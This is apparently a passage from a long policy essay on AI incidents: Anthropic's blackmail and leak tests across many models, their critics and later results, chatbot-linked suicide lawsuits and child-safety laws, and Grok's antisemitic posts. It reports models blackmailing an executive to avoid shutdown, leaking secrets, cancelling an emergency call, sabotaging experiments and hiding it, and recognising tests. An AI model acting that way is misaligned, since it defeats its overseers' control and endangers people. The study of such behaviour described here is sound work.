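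Arvind Narayanan, who later argued for treating AI as a normal technology, told NPR at the time that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. He believes the response should match the harm, but he still blamed the company for an episode that had injured nobody.

### How the blackmail tests worked

Anthropic found alarming behaviour in Claude Opus 4 before release because it was looking for it. The model's system card, a long safety report that accompanies a new model, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to some emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

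Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so Anthropic designed the scenario to leave it only blackmail or accepting its replacement.

According to the same document, Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic thought this was largely because the early version readily obeyed harmful instructions. It worked to correct that, but had no results from Apollo's tests for the finished model. Anthropic judged that its findings did not amount to a major new risk, and it released Claude Opus 4. The blackmail, a familiar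 crime that needs much less explanation than scheming, was the detail that received widespread attention.

A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that monitors email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. Alex discovers that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. Other emails imply that honest persuasion has failed and that nobody who could overrule Kyle can be reached in time.

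The researchers varied two kinds of pressure: the threat of replacement, and a conflict of goals in which the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a global outlook. In a second scenario, a supposed rival company asked for confidential defence blueprints, which the model could leak. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each model did the harmful thing.

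| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
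| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The popular summary that AI models will blackmail people to save themselves fits some of these models much better than others. Having a conflicting goal made little difference to Claude Opus 4's behaviour. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a conflicting goal, but almost never when replacement was the only pressure. A low rate of harmful behaviour in one scenario also doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, since Qwen3-235B rarely used blackmail but leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs.

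With neither pressure present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in one run of 100. This control condition shows that coming across a secret was not enough to make the models resort to blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The researchers also built a scenario they called extremely contrived, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. They left out models that seemed to misunderstand the set-up. Most of the ten remaining models cancelled the call in at least some runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%.

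### What a staged crime can show

Anthropic itself stated the main limits of the tests. The models had to choose between failure and harm, while a real workplace usually offers other options. The prompts also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have led a model to assume it was meant to use the affair. The company knew of no such case in real use.

The most common criticism is that the researchers kept adjusting the scenario until they got the result they wanted. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this criticism on Fox Business in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he called the study irresponsible and said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that blackmail was the only logical result in the scenario.

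The point about revisions is basically accurate. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* But he also said he was shocked when the same prompts worked on other companies' models. The researchers had tuned the scenario only against two Claude models, and a quirk of those two would not easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96%.

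Because the scenario was tuned, the 96% rate describes one carefully selected situation and is almost useless for predicting how often an office assistant will blackmail its employer. Anthropic did not claim that it could predict this. One of its researchers defended the work as an existence proof, saying that nobody had instructed the models to do harm, and that they did so even though the company had trained them not to behave like this even in unrealistic situations.

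A critic of the original scenario then tried a more ordinary one, in which the company was switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model and the staff behaved professionally, apart from the executive with the affair in some versions. The model attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it accepted the change in only about half of them. In others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical objections. The critic found this more alarming than the original. The results changed drastically after an edit to a line in the instructions that asked the model to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. This finding makes the behaviour less mysterious but not much less of a practical concern, because a company could easily write a line like that without expecting any trouble.

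*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, raised a broader objection. It compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which it argued had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The criticism about anecdotes does not really fit the 16-model study, which had control conditions and 100 runs for each result. The lack of theory is a fairer complaint, because Anthropic could not say how much of the blackmail came from something like a drive for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

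The models may have known that they were in a test. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

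More comfortingly, simply raising the question of a test made blackmail much rarer in the same experiment. The model thought it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, thought the situation was real in 21.4% and did not decide in the rest. Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the rates in the table.

### What later models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from early training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Later training should have corrected this, but at the time of Claude 4 it consisted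 mostly of ordinary chats without tool use.

The obvious fix, training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test, reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind each good choice reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Those examples barely resemble the blackmail scenario, so the model is less likely to have just memorised the right answer to a famous test.

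Memorisation and recognition are still a problem because a perfect score is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because the model had often written that it was being tested. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) replicated the blackmail and leak scenarios, found clear refusals from every model in the leak scenario, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

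In 2026 tests of 22 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and recent Claude models resorted to blackmail in 0 or 1% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. Developers can evidently prevent the behaviour, but nothing has forced all of them to do so.

New scenarios have also produced new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project in which models could interfere with an experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Several Claude and OpenAI models also interfered, but told the team. The researchers were deliberately searching for such failures, so these rates have the same limits as the earlier ones.

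The calm after May 2025 was therefore justified for blackmail by Claude, and premature for the wider problem of agents acting against their operators.

Sacks also argued that, a year later, nobody had seen this behaviour outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe one real case that comes close. An AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, trying to coerce him into reversing the decision by damaging his reputation. This was not strictly blackmail, because the agent had no secret to threaten him with.

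### In the press and in politics

By 23 May 2025 the national press had reported the blackmail result. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered it alongside Anthropic's decision to rate the model Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, a rating that mostly concerned nuclear and biological weapons. Fortune (2025) described the scenario as fictional, and BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included the important caveat that the model could only choose between blackmail and replacement. A month later, Fortune (2025) covered the 16-model study and its blackmail rates. On the whole, these reporters did not hide how artificial the tests were.

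Later retellings were less accurate. In the Fox Business programme on which Sacks appeared, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but the researchers had given the models full access to the company's email. By 2026 a viewer could therefore hear two wrong accounts, first that all the models had broken into systems and then that they had only done as they were told.

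A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The results needed to be vivid enough, in this person's account, to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it. This gives some support to Sacks's complaint about headlines, although a result can be useful for publicity and still be true.

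It also means the tests were partly an attempt to draw attention to misalignment, and with Sacks the attempt backfired. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and did not single out the blackmail study, but by 2026 he was attacking the study itself.

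California's SB 53 was introduced more than four months before the system card was published, so the tests cannot explain its origin. They might have helped it to pass, but the law's findings do not mention them. The law's exemption for deception in staged evaluations would have covered the blackmail. In that respect, legislators treated staged misbehaviour much as Sacks does, as something that counts only when it happens outside the test.

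It is harder to judge whether the blackmail tests influenced two other decisions, the Senate's 2025 vote on a moratorium on state AI laws and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the largest AI developers. Both had other causes and supporters, and the tests being in the news that year is not enough to count either decision as a reaction to them. Showing a link would require evidence such as a legislator citing the results in debate.

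### Why neither case resembles the leaked memo

The closest prediction is in *AI 2027*, where a leaked memo about a misaligned model causes an outcry that leads to subpoenas and foreign demands for a pause. The blackmail tests are similar on the surface, because an AI company had evidence that its most capable model would act against the people in charge of it. Newspapers reported this evidence, but no comparable crisis followed.

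But the quiet response of 2025 is weak evidence against the forecast in *AI 2027*, because the circumstances were different. Anthropic published the evidence itself and explained its limits, so there was no leak, no cover-up for Congress to investigate and no whistleblower to call as a witness. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* secretly sabotages real research, whereas Claude Opus 4 acted in a made-up company and, according to Anthropic, nearly always described its actions openly. The fictional newspaper story also includes findings about biological weapons and mass unemployment, and appears when most people already dislike the company.

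Sydney is further from the memo in most ways, although it did involve real people and a possible missed warning. Nobody showed that Microsoft's managers had read the Indian complaint and launched anyway. Such evidence would have made the story closer to the one in *AI 2027*.

The bioweapon evaluation of July 2027 in the same scenario is a better match for the blackmail tests. It alarms the government, but the story describes no public reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares were more pessimistic, and If Anyone Builds It counts the blackmail among the warnings that met with a collective shrug. That is unfair to Anthropic, which changed how it trains its models, but it describes Sacks reasonably well, although he was also annoyed.

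## Deaths linked to chatbots: lawsuits, hearings and new laws

On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Less than a year later, California passed a law on companion chatbots, programs people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Neither Bing's threats nor the blackmail tests led to a similar lawsuit or law.

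In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on an app called Chai. A Belgian minister called the death a serious precedent, and the app's developer added a message directing users to help. But the newspaper withheld the man's name, his widow stayed anonymous, and no lawsuit seems to have followed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

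Users of Character.AI chat with invented characters, many borrowed from films and television. The main court document in Garcia's case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order that Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. The companies had asked her to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order contains no findings about what happened to Sewell.

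Garcia alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual. He spent more time alone and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. He died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters.

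Garcia relied mainly on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. She alleged that the defect was the characters' human-like design. Characters mimicked stuttering and typing, and many insisted they were real people. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two men had earlier worked at Google, where they built LaMDA, the model Blake Lemoine believed was sentient.

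Google said it had not made or distributed the app. Conway let the claims against Google continue because Garcia alleged that the company had supplied the underlying technology and computing power, and that its own researchers had identified the danger. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

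The defendants relied mostly on the First Amendment. They argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot produces, even though the chatbot itself has no free speech rights. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes their argument that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide.

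Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and a better argument might have changed her mind later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately against such a decision.

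The companies also denied that the app was a product. Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. This case will not resolve it, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death.

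### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages but no one intervened. Their claims are for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

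OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It blamed misuse of the product, noted that its terms required parental consent for users under 18, and said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. This does not necessarily contradict the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times over several months and still write harmful things in between. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had given much the same explanation for Sydney's behavior.

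Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the model's design fostered dependence, citing its memory for intimate details, its imitation of empathy and its sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them).

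A judge grouped these suits with the Raines' and four others in February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists all 12. Several plaintiffs allege that they themselves suffered psychological harm. A bank filed one suit for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son. He allegedly had delusions about her that ChatGPT had encouraged. Matthew Raine opposed the grouping, while OpenAI supported it. The order halted most activity in the cases until a single judge could take them over. Grouping may prevent contradictory rulings, but the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

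Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, and expected all three to join the same proceeding. The claims have also spread beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures.

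Some cases concern violence against other people. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

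### What the companies changed

Character Technologies announced extra safety measures, including a pop-up directing users to a crisis line, at about the time Garcia sued. Its biggest change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. This removed the app's main function for an entire age group, so the company gave up much more than Microsoft did when it limited Bing.

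OpenAI moved faster, announcing parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, and releasing them at the end of the month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began work on software to estimate a user's age.

The companies adopted these measures under pressure, though none was legally required at the time. Both faced claims for damages, and Character Technologies announced its ban the day after two senators introduced a bill that would impose one. It is hard to say how much each pressure contributed.

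Many users, however, resisted changes to their chatbots, as they had with Bing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many customers complained of losing a companion, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for subscribers. The Raines filed their suit over the same model later that month.

### From the Senate hearing to state law

On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and another mother testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia asked Congress to protect existing product liability law, forbid "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, and require age checks, safety tests and crisis procedures. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. She said Character Technologies had refused to show her Sewell's final messages, claiming they were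 trade secrets.

Five days earlier the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, limited children's use and informed parents. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC had not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

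State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's law, SB 243, on 30 January 2025, before the Raine case and 100 days after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

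SB 243 requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for the state to act.

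| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Seven companies must report on chatbot risks to children | Binding demand for information; no limit on products |
| New York companion law, 2025 | A procedure for talk of suicide; regular reminders that the companion is not human | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, a suicide procedure, breaks and content limits for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports to the state begin in July 2027 |
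| GUARD Act (federal) | Age checks; no AI companions for minors; fines for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide | Introduced 28 October 2025; not law as of August 2026 |
| New York S 9051 | No companion chatbots for under-18s; fines of up to $25,000 per violation | Passed the legislature in June 2026; needs the governor's signature to become law |

Tech Times reported the passage of the last bill under the headline *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), as if it were already law. Many other states have taken up the subject, and in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills by August, most of which may never pass.

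Congress has been slower. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing, and other bipartisan pairs of senators followed with their own bills. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes one by John Curtis and Adam Schiff. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another that would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

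On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package of online child safety measures by a large majority, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that the Senate had different versions of some of them. In August a Senate committee approved four bills, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Almost no one in Congress was defending the status quo, but 22 months after Garcia's suit the two chambers still disagreed about what to pass.

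### State lawsuits and the prosecutors' letters

Without waiting for new laws, several state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Florida sued the company the same month. In September, the state's attorney general proposed a law that would require companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes to pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

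Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of a harmful product. A state that sues over misleading claims does not usually have to prove that a particular conversation led to a particular death, so its case is easier to prove than the Raines'.

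In the latest step, on 3 December 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the group acted after AI chats were linked to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. In the Florida case, a 14-year-old had talked to a Character.AI chatbot.

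Twenty-one prosecutors signed, among them the district attorneys of all five New York City boroughs. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) sets out the five safeguards they requested:

- Chatbots should refuse information that could facilitate gun violence.
- A user who mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent should trigger a crisis procedure, and calling the conversation role-play should not switch it off.
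- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms.
- Companies should refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.
- Companies should publish their firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The referral request responds to OpenAI's failure to alert the police about the Canadian attacker. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. A lower threshold might save lives, but it would also send the police to many people who were only venting or writing fiction, and could discourage suicidal users from confiding at all.

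The letters are non-binding requests for meetings. They came from an organisation that campaigns against gun violence, one day after the Supreme Court heard a challenge to state and local bans on semi-automatic rifles. The organisation fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur.

### Why this path moved faster

Unlike the Sydney and blackmail episodes, these cases involved bereaved families, courts and legislators. Sewell's and Adam's families could sue. Once a judge lets a lawsuit continue, it proceeds on the court's timetable, and it can force a company to hand over internal documents. The parents could then describe the same events to legislators, with a name and a photograph, without having to explain the technology. Garcia, a lawyer herself, was well placed to do this.

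The lawsuits could begin without a new law because product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already applied to dangerous goods and false claims. Lawyers had also spent several years adapting these laws to social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, worked on the first Character.AI suit and then on many of the suits against OpenAI. The state attorneys general had a recent model in the claims that Meta settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix note how closely the states' October complaints resemble those claims.

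The experience of social media also helped, because many politicians regretted acting on it too late. Concern for children is unusually bipartisan too. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 attacked state regulation of AI, but it called for his administration's proposed national framework to leave state child safety laws in place. David Sacks could dismiss a contrived blackmail test as a publicity exercise, but that argument would be much harder to make to a parent about a child's death.

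The record fits the view that a serious incident forces action, at least by the states. The deaths were visible, and binding rules followed well within Birkland's two years. The view that the response should match the harm also predicts this, so these cases don't show which view is right. They are, however, evidence against the claim that people will explain every incident away.

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Opposing child safety outright would make a company look terrible, so the dispute is now over how the laws define the products they cover. Even SB 243 leaves out customer service bots and some voice assistants. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could plausibly include or exclude a general assistant such as ChatGPT,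 the subject of most of the lawsuits since 2025.

### Can anyone prove that a chatbot caused a death?

Suicide rarely has a single cause. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, and OpenAI has said Adam Raine showed signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can reply that the app caused or worsened the illness, as Garcia alleged, but a jury would have to work out the order of events from chat logs and family memories. Habib's lawyers have tried to rule out other explanations, saying that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

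The number of cases is weak evidence that chatbots cause suicides, because so many people use these products. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. If they died by suicide at the average rate, the total would be roughly 70,000 a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

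The same calculation should worry the companies, because if chatbots raised the risk by just 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and no one could detect the increase by counting deaths. A 1% decrease would save about as many people and be just as hard to detect. Chat logs may show that a particular reply was reckless, but only careful studies of large groups of users could show the overall effect.

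This uncertainty matters less to legislators than to a jury. A crisis procedure imposes little burden and would be sensible even if chatbots had never contributed to a death. A ban for all minors needs better evidence, because it also takes the product away from teenagers who benefit from it. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes this argument against blanket bans. She also thinks that many of the bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification, and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards.

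### What the rules leave out

The new laws mainly concern companion chatbots and the age of their users. They would not stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers or a model from deceiving its developers. Several of the dead were adults, including Shamblin, so a ban for minors would not have protected them, though SB 243's suicide procedure applies to users of any age.

A law to protect suicidal teenagers addresses the problem it was written for, so it seems too harsh to call it misdirected, as Yudkowsky and Soares might. It would be a mistake only if legislators believed it had dealt with the risks of AI as a whole.

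Sycophancy is also connected to misalignment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback in training. A model that learns to win approval, when its developers wanted it to be helpful, is mildly misaligned. The plaintiffs allege instead that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. If they are right, the fault lies in the company's aims, and better alignment research would not have fixed it. Either way, SB 243 regulates reminders and crisis messages but not how models are trained.

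Liability reaches further than the statutes, because a company facing damages has a reason to change whatever caused the harm, including how it trains its models. The October state suits already go beyond children and companionship. They mention "rogue" agents and OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa's case owes much of its force to the deaths of teenagers, but it could also bring a kind of misbehaviour that legislators have mostly ignored before a judge.

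### Did anyone foresee it?

None of the scenarios examined earlier predicted this kind of incident or this route to regulation. The omission is most surprising in *AI 2027*, which appeared more than five months after Garcia sued, when her case was already in the news. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay came closest because it included emotional chatbots, but it did not discuss how they might harm a lonely teenager.

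*AI 2027* dismisses the courts, and events have not proved it wrong, since no judge in these cases has restricted the development of a more capable model. But nothing in the scenario suggests that families and state attorneys general would become two of the industry's most persistent opponents.

Google employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" that language models produce, according to allegations summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In 2021 Google refused to let Shazeer and De Freitas release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies.

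## Grok's antisemitic posts and the government response

The families in the chatbot lawsuits could use existing law, and politicians of both parties wanted to help them. In July 2025 several governments had to decide within days what to do about Grok, but not all of them had both the power and the will to act. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July it wrote posts praising Adolf Hitler. The next day a Turkish court blocked some of its posts for insulting the country's president, and within a week xAI announced an American military contract worth up to $200 million.

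### The posts and xAI's explanations

On 4 July Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the same weekend the company changed the bot's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

The posts continued for hours on 8 July. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025) reprints some of them. Grok recommended Hitler as the man to deal with an X user, called itself "MechaHitler" and mocked people with Jewish surnames. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about one user and gave advice on breaking into his home. That evening xAI paused Grok's replies. A statement on Grok's account, quoted by Notes from Poland (2025), promised to remove the posts and to block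 hate speech before Grok published it. Three days later, members of Congress complained that many of the posts were still online.

xAI's explanation changed over the following weeks. On 9 July Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. But some of the Nazi references appeared without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The apology described there blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI said it had removed the faulty code, rebuilt the system around it and would publish Grok's new instructions.

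In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave lawmakers a fuller account in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said the update had accidentally switched some old instructions back on, including directions to "tell it like it is" and to match the user's tone. She wrote that xAI had not altered the underlying model and had since added more testing before release.

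This may not be the whole explanation. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that antisemitic posts had already come to light at the weekend, before the update. If that is right, the deliberate change to Grok's instructions is an obvious possible cause. Grok's answer to a Polish fact-checker was that Musk's Friday update had made it more right-wing, but a chatbot's explanation of why its output has changed is unreliable, so this adds little.

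### How a change in instructions works so quickly

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it continues a text. Changing them substantially takes a lot of computing. Instructions, like the hidden ones in Bing's chatbot, are text at the start of each conversation, so a developer can edit them in minutes and change the replies to everyone at once.

When Grok replies to posts on X, those posts become part of the text it continues, along with its instructions. If the instructions tell it to match the posts' tone, an extremist thread is likely to produce an extremist reply. Other users may then quote or build on that reply, which gives the model more extremist text to continue. Deleting those instructions can stop this quickly.

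Lim could therefore be right that the model had not changed, but that is only partly reassuring. The members of Congress had asked why anyone should blame only the missing filters when the model produced Nazi ideology so readily without them. The model must have learned to write such material, and the instructions made it much more likely to do so in public. Even after a company has tested a model thoroughly, new instructions can cause a disaster if nobody tests them.

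### What governments did in July

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Binding? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Court in Ankara | Ordered the blocking of 50 posts | Yes | X removed some and hid others in Turkey |
| 9 July | Polish government | Asked the European Commission to investigate | No | The Commission opened a case on Grok in January 2026, after the image scandal |
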